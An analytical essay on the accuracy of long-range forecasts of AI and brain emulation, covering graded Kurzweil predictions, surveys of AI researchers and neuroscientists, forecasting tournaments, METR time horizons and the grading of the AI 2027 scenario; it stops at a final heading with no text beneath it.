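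Everyone agreed on only five of the statements, and marked all five false. These concerned lifelike virtual presence: phone calls with three-dimensional images projected through eyewear, artificial touch that felt completely real, and remote encounters, including sexual ones, that people often preferred to meeting in person. The two highest-scoring predictions were that there would still be a human underclass, and that privacy would remain a major political issue despite nearly unbreakable encryption. The privacy prediction was a good one for 1999, but the underclass prediction raised the score while providing little information.

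The predictions closest to uploading and superintelligence had mixed results. Kurzweil expected that by 2019 a computer costing a few thousand dollars would match the human brain, which he put at 20 million billion calculations a second. A $2,000 graphics card in 2025 was still about 200 times too slow. He was right that massively parallel neural networks would be in wide use, which few people expected in 1999, but he paired them with genetic algorithms, which matter far less. He also wrongly expected researchers to copy the networks' design from brain scans.

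Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 people would fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions, each with its own wiring. This statement drew more "cannot decide" marks than any other on the list. Neuroscientists had known about these regions for about a century, and readers doubted that the statement was a prediction. On neural implants, Kurzweil's cautious predictions were more accurate than his bold ones. He expected retinal implants to exist in 2019 but to help only a small proportion of blind people, and by then a few hundred people had received the best-known device. He also expected people with paralysed legs to walk and climb stairs routinely, using nerve stimulation and robotic supports, but they still cannot do so routinely.

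A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought that, in both sets of predictions, Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but was much better on software. Several of his software predictions, such as live captions and machine translation in ordinary conversation, came true only shortly before 2019. If the pattern is real, his dates for AI are more credible than his dates for uploading, because uploading depends on biology at nearly every step. But the pattern is one reader's impression, and nobody has tested it by scoring the three kinds of prediction separately.

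Some readers suggested that Kurzweil gets the facts right and the timing wrong. He could be about ten years early, which would move his date for human-level AI from 2029 to 2039. Or he could expect everything to happen twice as fast as it does, which would move the date to 2059, measured from 1999. One reader gave the first theory a 15% chance and the second 25%, leaving most of the probability on there being no simple rule. The individual predictions support that view. Some, such as those about nanotube computers, are nowhere near coming true. Two others, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, went from false to true within months because of the pandemic. The technology had been good enough for years, but people had preferred to meet in person. Kurzweil's errors about virtual reality are therefore not a good reason to add ten or thirty years to his date for AI.

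### Predictions of human-level AI

Kurzweil is one forecaster with one method, but in a 2012 study Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, made over about sixty years by scientists, philosophers, writers and others. They separated these predictions from other kinds of claims, such as scenarios (cheap, copyable AI would cause mass unemployment) and plans (scanning a brain would produce an AI). They then reduced each prediction to a single year, as close as they could get to the forecaster's median date.

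The predicted dates differed by many decades. The most common prediction, made in over a third of cases, was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years later. Cynics say forecasters choose twenty years because it is soon enough to be interesting but too far off for anyone to hold them to it. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to benefit before they die, and found no support for it.

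The clustering is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it looks, since a forecaster who gives AI the same 3% chance of arriving each year will always name a median date about 23 years away. The collection is also a poor sample of opinion, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a date than people who expect it in two centuries or never.

The study's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like old predictions that had already failed. The comparison with experts was mistaken, because the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" was one of several entries. An expert who built a model would therefore have counted as a non-expert, and an amateur who relied on an expert's opinion could have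 counted as an expert. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, noticed the error in 2016, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made it.

When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, it found that researchers who worked specifically on AGI gave considerably earlier dates than other AI researchers. That could be because they knew more, or because people who think AGI is near are more likely to choose to work on it. The data can't be used to tell which explanation is right. The error therefore removes a reason to think expertise is worthless here without giving a reason to trust it.

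Counting predicted dates also leaves out the quality of the reasoning behind them, so Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five cases closely in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, including Kurzweil's 1999 book. The earliest was the plan for a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, whose organisers hoped that ten people could make a significant advance towards thinking machines in one summer. Another was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on the AI of the 1960s. A count of dates would omit his arguments, although they are worth more study than most of the 95 dates.

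### Why graders disagree about futurists

Dan Luu, a software engineer, graded a group of futurists in 2022 and was much harsher than Armstrong. To avoid choosing people whose records he already knew, he took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He rated Kurzweil 7% accurate, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, had been too vague to score. Luu thought the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything, knew little about the details of most subjects they discussed, and never seriously examined their past mistakes.

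Luu also looked at people who had done better. The programmer Steve Yegge scored about 50% on nine predictions about software. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against dramatic change. Luu admitted he had picked these people from memory because he knew they had done well, so the comparison is biased. Most of Yegge's predictions were for only five to ten years ahead. Caplan's method, as Luu noted, cannot predict a big change until that change is almost certain, so it is little use for predicting when superintelligence will arrive.

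Karnofsky came to a more favourable conclusion in the same year, that the record of futurists "seems … fine". He had paid Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, to collect and grade the predictions of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov and Clarke were right somewhat less than half the time, and Heinlein did clearly worse. The writers made these predictions casually, often decades ahead, and were not trying to be well calibrated. Karnofsky thought they did well enough that nobody should dismiss long-range forecasting as hopeless.

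Luu and Karnofsky disagree partly because they graded different people, but also because Luu marked predictions as written, so a correct idea with a wrong date or an exaggerated scale usually failed. If a futurist makes 100 predictions, and 10 come true exactly and another 35 roughly, a strict grader reports 10% and a lenient one 45%. Luu gave Kurzweil 7% and Armstrong's volunteers gave him 42%, probably because Luu graded more strictly and used a list of Kurzweil's better-known predictions, while Armstrong's 172 statements included many modest ones.

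Luu and Karnofsky also had different questions. Luu wanted to know whose predictions to rely on, and a writer who is wrong nine times in ten is no help with that. Karnofsky wanted to know whether people can foresee anything several decades ahead, and for that purpose a 40% success rate on difficult questions is encouraging. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that robots would exist in 2014 but would be neither common nor very good. A more excitable writer would have got this wrong, yet it receives the same score as a prediction that the poor will still exist.

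### What old forecasts can teach

In his 2019 review, Muehlhauser examined old long-range forecasts to learn how well people make them, and concluded that they provide very little evidence. Many are too vague to score. Others are precise, but nobody recorded the facts needed to check them. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so their calibration is unknown. There is seldom a simple method to compare the forecasts with, so it is also unknown how hard they were to make. Most forecasters also had little to gain from being accurate.

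*The Year 2000*, which Muehlhauser checked, has several of these faults, although it was one of the most serious attempts at forecasting of its time. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published it in 1967 with a list of a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Some are easy to grade, such as pervasive business use of computers (right) and artificial moons to light large areas at night (wrong). But the list also includes "extensive" use of robots, and a grader would have to decide whether the use of welding machines in car factories counts as extensive.

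In 2002 the technology planner Richard Albright reported that a panel grading Kahn and Wiener's list thought fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. If "very likely" means at least an 80% chance, Kahn and Wiener should have had 80 or more successes, so they were badly overconfident. In computing and communications, however, about 80% of the predictions were right, which is consistent with "very likely". The other subjects, including medicine and materials, lowered the average.

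The split resembles the one that Armstrong's commenter noticed in Kurzweil's predictions, but treating it as a rule would be risky because computing followed one unusually steady trend throughout the period, and nobody in 1967 could be sure that the trend would last. Muehlhauser proposes that forecasters write down precise forecasts with probabilities now, as Open Philanthropy had begun to do for its own grants, although forecasts of events twenty years ahead can't be scored until then.

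## Surveys of AI researchers and neuroscientists

A survey combines hundreds of specialists' answers to the same question, so its result depends less on one person's habits than Kurzweil's predictions do. But averaging the answers cannot remove an error that most of them share. The result also depends on who replies and how the question is worded.

### Neuroscientists' dates for emulation

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists about how brains store long-term memories and when someone will emulate a brain. In 2024 they emailed 273 researchers who had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and 33 replied (12.1%). They also emailed 3,830 researchers who had presented work at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 replied (7.3%). Everyone who finished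 the survey received a gift card worth $75 or $20.

The survey counted an emulation only if nobody could tell it from the original by its behaviour, which for a human being is close to uploading. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. The median answers were:

| Animal | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
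|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These dates are much later than the engineers'. The neuroscientists expect a mouse brain to be emulated at about the date Sandberg's 2014 model gives for a human brain. They also put 60 years between mouse and human, whereas the 2008 roadmap put one or two decades. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, which is a little over ten doublings. Computing power would grow that much in 11 to 20 years on the roadmap's trends, but the cost of mapping neurons, which has halved about every five years since 1986, would take about 51 years to fall by the same factor. The neuroscientists' gap therefore fits the view that scanning is the main obstacle, though their dates alone cannot confirm that they reasoned this way.

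The human date is less precise than it looks because respondents had to choose from a list that went up in tens from 2025 to 2095, followed by 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". The closest option for anyone who expected a date between about 2110 and 2137 was 2125.

More than 90% of the people invited did not reply. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so probably few people responded because of an interest in uploading. The authors had their own interests in the results. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, McKenzie has published on preserving brains for future medicine, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book called *The Future Loves You: How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. People who want to preserve brains have a reason to hope that neuroscientists think preserved brains keep their memories. The forecast dates matter less to them, because a preserved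 brain can be stored until the technology exists.

### What a preserved brain might retain

About 70% of the respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. They agreed much less about what a scan would have to measure. A majority thought that reading out a memory would require the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. This is a finer level of detail than a wiring map or the levels most participants in the 2007 Oxford workshop chose. An emulation might still not have to track every molecule as it runs, since a scanner might need to detect certain proteins only to work out how strong a synapse is.

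Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked for the probability that an emulation could in theory reproduce an animal's long-term memories. The median answer was 40% if researchers had a detailed map of the animal's preserved brain but recordings of activity only from other members of its species, and 62% if they also had recordings from the same animal's brain cells. The lower figure is more relevant to people, because nobody has a realistic way to record from all the cells of a living human brain.

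Respondents may be more divided than these medians suggest. On the related question of whether a well-preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories, the median estimate was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, with few near the median. Engram researchers gave a median of 30% and COSYNE attendees 50%, but there were so few engram researchers that this difference could easily be due to chance. Respondents who gave higher probabilities also tended to expect higher ones from their colleagues.

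The probabilities are hard to reconcile with the dates. Someone who gives emulation a 62% chance of being possible even with all those data can hardly be 90% confident that somebody will emulate a human by 2200, unless by some other method. The two medians could come from different people, but it seems more likely that many respondents answered the question about dates as if success were certain. If so, 2125 is too early as an unconditional median. Only about 10% of respondents gave less than a 10% chance that anyone would ever emulate a human.

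### Why 22% and 62% do not conflict

A much larger survey seems to show more doubt. In *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience*, Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues (2026) collected email addresses from ten years of papers in neuroscience journals and sent 280,225 invitations in spring 2025. Of the people whose addresses worked, 3,164 (1.39%) responded, and 2,657 answered enough questions to be included. Only 21.85% partly or totally agreed that advances in neuroscience "will achieve 'mental uploading'", meaning the transfer of a human's mental activity to a synthetic device.

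Navarro-Peña and colleagues compare this figure with the 62% from the earlier survey and describe their own respondents as more conservative. They may be, but the 21.85% is the share of respondents who agreed that uploading will happen, while the 62% is the median probability that respondents gave. If every neuroscientist gave uploading a 40% chance, the median would be 40%, but the share who agreed that it will happen might be zero.

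The statements also differ. The 62% is the estimated chance that an emulation of an animal could in theory be made if researchers already had a complete map of its brain and detailed recordings. Navarro-Peña and colleagues asked whether neuroscience will in fact transfer a human mind. Suppose a neuroscientist gives the emulation a 62% chance with complete data, and gives researchers a 30% chance of ever collecting such data from a person. The chance of both is about 19%, so this neuroscientist could consistently answer 62% in the first survey and "disagree" in the second. A person could also accept that a perfect emulation is possible but deny that anyone's mental activity has been transferred to it.

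Philosophical beliefs probably explain some of the doubt about uploading, but not all of it. In the larger survey, 64% agreed that all mental activity is reducible to the functioning of the brain, but only 35% agreed that a human being is a set of functions that could run on different physical materials. Uploading requires something like the second belief. The respondents who hold it considerably outnumber those who expect uploading, so some must accept the idea but doubt that uploading will be achieved. On average, respondents thought scientists understand about 32% of the brain.

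With about 2,600 answers, random error would be less than two percentage points either way. The 98.6% who did not respond are a much bigger source of uncertainty. Navarro-Peña and colleagues say that the subject may have attracted people already interested in the relation between mind and brain, and that their sample overrepresents older men from Western countries. Many respondents were clinicians or cognitive scientists, whose work is less related to brain modelling than that of COSYNE attendees. The survey gives no date for uploading, so it cannot support or contradict the median of 2125.

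### AI researchers' dates for machines

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about high-level machine intelligence, defined strictly to cover every task. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. They received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake.

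| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for tasks in 2022, a year earlier than the figure in the 2023 survey's paper.)

In 2016, the surveyed AI researchers forecast that AI would be able to do every task by 2061, 45 years later. By the end of 2024, the forecast wait had fallen to 18 years. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed, and the other 19 reflect a change of opinion or a change in who replied. The forecast date has now moved substantially earlier in two successive survey rounds, which is limited evidence that AI researchers have been slow to adjust to the speed of progress.

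The sample may also make the forecast dates too late. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals the survey draws on. These staff see the newest systems first, though they also have financial reasons to be optimistic. The answers were also 21 months old when they appeared, a long time in this field.

A small poll from October 2026 suggests that opinion has moved further. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on a Romanian technology site, reports that the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when AGI would arrive. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. These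 groups make up 66% of the researchers, so the middle respondent expected AGI within five years. Only 6% thought superintelligence already existed. The poll's definition covers only intellectual work, while AI Impacts also counts physical tasks, so the results are not simply an update of the 2042 date. More than half of the researchers thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must hold that view and also think AGI is here or less than five years away.

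In 2024 the median respondent to AI Impacts' survey gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The question covered every way AI might cause such an outcome, so the result doesn't measure how much researchers fear misuse.

### How the wording changes the date

Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap in the 2023 survey between the forecast dates for automating every task and every occupation, and in 2024 it was still 56 years. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date for occupations to economic deployment, but the survey question was about feasibility, not adoption. "Every task" may make respondents think of tasks that computers already do well, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons, plumbers and other workers who are hard to replace.

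Neither wording is clearly right, so quoting only the 2042 date leaves out half of the evidence. Both dates have been moving earlier and the gap between them has been shrinking, which makes the direction of the change more believable than either date.

Forecasts also depend on how survey organisers ask about time. They ask some respondents for the number of years until machines have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching the threshold, and others for the probability that machines will reach it within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. A consistent forecaster would express the same beliefs either way. In a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022) found that people asked for years predicted an average wait 57% shorter than people asked for probabilities. In a statistical model that included both the wording and the respondents'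 backgrounds, only the wording significantly predicted their dates. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of such framing at 10 to 15 years in the more recent surveys.

Nobody has established the cause. Asking for the year with a 90% chance seems to imply that the machine will arrive, while a person asked about the next 20 years can easily reply with a small number. The statistical method may add to the effect. The researchers fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three answers to get a full forecast, then combine the curves. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 23% within 50. A curve through those points reaches 50% after about 130 years, although the respondent gave no estimate beyond 50 years. The method also assumes that the probability eventually reaches 100%, so it cannot represent the view that such machines may never exist.

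The method of combining the curves matters less. The original analysis of the 2016 survey averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. Zhang and colleagues instead took the medians of the numbers that define the curves, which are less sensitive to extreme answers. This moved the 2016 survey's date from 2061 to 2058.

### Asking the same people again

Forecasts can differ between two surveys because people changed their minds or because different people replied. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues wrote again in 2019 to the 352 people who had answered in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and 49 had given answers that could be matched across the two surveys. As a group, these 49 had predicted a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2062, and in 2019 they moved that date to 2076.

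The passing of three years would explain only part of this change. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, the wait would have stayed at 46 years and the date would have moved only to 2065, which leaves 11 years unexplained. The change was not statistically significant, so it may be noise, but with only 49 people even a large change of opinion might not be significant. The result is therefore weak evidence that individual researchers hold stable views.

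New respondents in 2019 gave 2060, close to the 2058 from 2016, but for an easier threshold. Machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, instead of every task better and more cheaply than any worker. An easier threshold should have produced an earlier date, so forecasts among new respondents may also have shifted slightly later. If researchers did become more cautious between 2016 and 2019, they did so just before the rapid progress in language models that later led to earlier forecasts.

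### Milestones that have come due

The surveys also include forecasts of narrower achievements, some of which can be checked. Zhang and colleagues compared the forecasts with events up to January 2022.

| Milestone | 50% date given in 2016 | 50% date given in 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat top poker players | Mid-2021 | Not asked | Achieved July 2019 |
| Beat the human benchmark on Atari games | Late 2033 | 2024 | Achieved March 2020 |
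| Beat the best humans at the Angry Birds contest | Mid-2020 | Late 2022 | Not achieved by January 2022 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2059 | 2034 | Not achieved by January 2022 |

The Atari forecasts look especially poor. The 2016 group's forecast was more than 13 years too late. The 2019 group answered only five or six months before DeepMind published its result and still gave a median of 2024. Such examples are a biased selection, which makes researchers seem too cautious. A milestone expected in 2033 could enter the 2022 results only by arriving early, so the first successes counted tend to be those that forecasters dated too late.

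Counting all the milestones together avoids this problem. The probabilities that the 2016 group gave for each milestone by January 2022 add up to 3.92 expected successes, and there were two. The 2019 group's expected total was 1.65, and there was one. On this test the researchers were slightly too optimistic, but the margins of error were wide. Anything from one success to seven would have been consistent with the 2016 group's forecasts, and anything from none to four with the 2019 group's. The 2016 forecasts are also hard to grade because the survey asked when a leading laboratory could achieve each milestone within a year if it chose to, and nobody may have tried very hard at milestones such as winning at Angry Birds.

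In 2019 researchers moved their forecasts for 13 of 18 milestones earlier, even though the new question required someone to have achieved the milestone and made it public. The forecast for a bestselling novel moved by about 25 years, and the one for good performance in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, by about 29. Their date for human-level machines hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between how soon respondents expected the milestones and how soon they expected human-level machines. Accurate milestone forecasts would therefore do little to show which respondents to trust about human-level machines. Zhang and colleagues planned to look for such a link as more milestones came due. The surveys offer no reward for accuracy, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panels are better suited to finding out who is accurate because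 they record many forecasts from the same people.

### Which digital mind comes first

A third kind of survey covers uploads and conscious machines together. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in early 2025 about digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The definition also required that a system could be benefited and harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human, so an emulated worm would probably not qualify. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and seven professional forecasters.

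In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median respondent gave digital minds a 20% chance of existing by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. Differences within the sample support this warning. The digital minds researchers gave a median of about 50% for 2040, while the forecasters gave 15%, although there were only seven forecasters, too few for a reliable comparison. A larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues also found a median date of 2050, both in a more representative sample of AI researchers and in a sample of the American public. This agreement could mean that the researchers have little special knowledge of the question.

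Caviola and Saad also asked which types of system could have experiences in principle, and which would be the first to have them:

| Type of system | Median chance that it could have experiences in principle | Median chance that it will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning systems | 70% | 50% |
| Brain simulations, including emulations | 88% | 15% |
| Other designs, such as brain-like chips | 85% | 10% |
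| No digital mind is ever created | – | 20% |

Respondents thus considered a simulated brain the most likely kind of computer to be conscious, but expected machine learning to produce a conscious computer first because companies are investing so much in it. One respondent mentioned the Human Brain Project's failure to meet its goals. The 15% is the chance that the first conscious computer will be a simulated brain. It differs from the chance that anyone will ever upload a person, since an upload could come after another kind of conscious computer, and the first simulated brain could be an animal's. These forecasts are also harder to check than any of the others, because scientists have no agreed test for subjective experience and might be unable to prove that a machine learning system met the definition.

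Several respondents thought that advanced AI might speed up emulation. If so, the AI researchers' dates are hard to reconcile with the neuroscientists' dates. A machine that does every task better than human workers would also be better at neuroscience, and on the median dates it would exist from 2042, 83 years before the first human emulation. Even the later date for automating every occupation, 2098, leaves 27 years. Physical experiments, ethical rules or a lack of demand could cause a long delay, but 83 years seems a long time for machines that are better than any neuroscientist. Anyone who accepts the 2042 date should probably expect human emulation well before 2125, if it is possible at all. Trusting the neuroscientists' date instead is a reason to doubt that such machines will arrive so soon or be as capable as the definition requires.

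## Tournaments, forecasting platforms and scenarios compared with recent AI progress

In a forecasting tournament, the same people give probabilities on many questions and receive scores as the answers become known. Platforms such as Metaculus work much the same way. Readers can also grade a scenario, a detailed story about the future, if it includes enough dates and numbers.

### How a tournament elicits and scores forecasts

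The organisers write questions with resolution rules, and each participant gives a probability for every yes-or-no question. For a date or a quantity, participants usually give several percentiles. Someone whose 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for an event are 2030, 2040 and 2060 gives it a 25% chance of happening by 2030. The organisers can therefore treat a date forecast as a series of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each year, and score them with the Brier formula or another proper scoring rule.

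Combining people's forecasts usually improves them. Suppose one person gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 60%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, but their average forecast of 40% gets a better score of 0.36. The average forecast never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average. The improvement equals the variance of the forecasts, so averaging helps most when people disagree.

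Nobody can score a forecast about the year 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament rewarded persuasive reasons as well as accuracy. According to Hadshar, who summarised the tournament's AI results with the institute, 169 people took part over four months, of whom 80 were superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) and 89 were experts. The institute wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other, and whether the most accurate forecasters on near-term questions held particular views about distant ones.

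### The tournament's questions about AI

The first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have now come due. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI on four tests:

| What AI achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
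| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of the four questions, the odds method used earlier for the optimist and the doubter favours the experts by between 2.2 and 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence because all four results have the same cause, the improvement of language models. The Olympiad question adds a further bias, since only an early success could have resolved it by 2025.

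The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 30 to 60 times as much as the machines actually did.

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and such questions favour simple rules.

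The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks. The experts' better forecasts of AI test results are therefore only a weak reason to trust them about superintelligence. The next questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Relying on Bostrom's judgment makes the question easy to settle, but means forecasters were partly predicting his standards for AGI.

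### The expert panel of 2026

In 2025 the institute started a standing panel that answers new questions every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems and the wording covers joint work, so Alpöge and Claude's proof would count if it is correct. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since shortened a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets software check proofs, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the experts' 60% is spread evenly over the years to 2040, about 7% of it falls before November 2026. An early success is some evidence that the experts underestimated how fast mathematics would progress, though it does not make the forecast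 wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's AGI forecasts from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If they do, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

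Without the condition, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and their median becomes about 2057. The threshold for AGI is also not entirely clear, because a footnote to the same results describes AGI as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile.

Using the panel's own opinion to settle a question avoids the need for a perfect test, but it has caused confusion. In an earlier round, the institute asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. A forecaster certain of moderate progress might still expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid", so an answer of 25% would be a prediction about opinions, not the probability of rapid progress. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised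 its report after critics pointed this out. *A major flaw* (2025), a forum post by one of the critics, also objected that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI. The 2026 question avoids the first problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

### Time horizons as a yardstick

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It records how long skilled people take over each task, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

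chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 10 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of tasks that take people two and a half hours, so its 80% horizon is two and a half hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work in human time, and the model itself may finish much faster.

In April 2026 the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The panel's experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. The forecasters had expected growth of this size to take about eight months.

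The median expert also expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings. METR's original 2025 study found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and at that rate the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The experts were therefore forecasting a marked slowdown. The superforecasters, who had been more sceptical than the experts in 2022, were closer to the trend.

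A rising horizon is a poor guide to when AI will automate a whole job. METR needs tasks that it can mark automatically, and these are tidier than most work. It also needs people to complete them, which is slow and expensive for tasks that last days, so its estimates become less certain as models improve. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter horizons on real research tasks. He says that OpenAI's 80% horizon on such work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend suggests. His data omit Anthropic, which he says has not published comparable detail.

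### AI 2027 and its grades

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, a fictional company automates coding and then AI research, and the automated research produces superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say in *The AI 2027 Report* that they based it on "trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI, and previous forecasting successes". In a wargame, people play the parts of companies and governments to see how each might react.

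A scenario this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, since each added detail lowers the chance that all of it comes true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says the team accepted this to offer specific hypotheses. They based the overall timing on Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder, an AI that outdoes the best human programmers, was 2030, about three years later than in the story. At publication, Kokotajlo and Lifland described themselves as "highly uncertain".

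To grade the scenario, its authors compared how fast things happened in the story and in reality:

pace = time taken in the scenario / time taken in reality

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario *AI 2027* was published. In the scenario, a leading company reached $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI took about six months, roughly a third of the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on all the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, were far behind. The scenario had them rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%.

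The grade depends on the method of combining the predictions. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. The grade for the 80% time horizon also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. The horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the authors' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they had published, which contained an error.

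In the scenario, AI research takes off between the start and end of 2027, or 21 to 32 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, this would take 32 to 49 months, which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly in future.

By August the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace and uses 75% to calculate new dates. Progress may have quickened, but the two estimates are not directly comparable because the project had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one on SWE-bench Verified that had gone badly. The project also admitted that the scenario's section on mid-2026 looked wrong, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects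 into one national effort.

### One report from Anthropic and a new forecast

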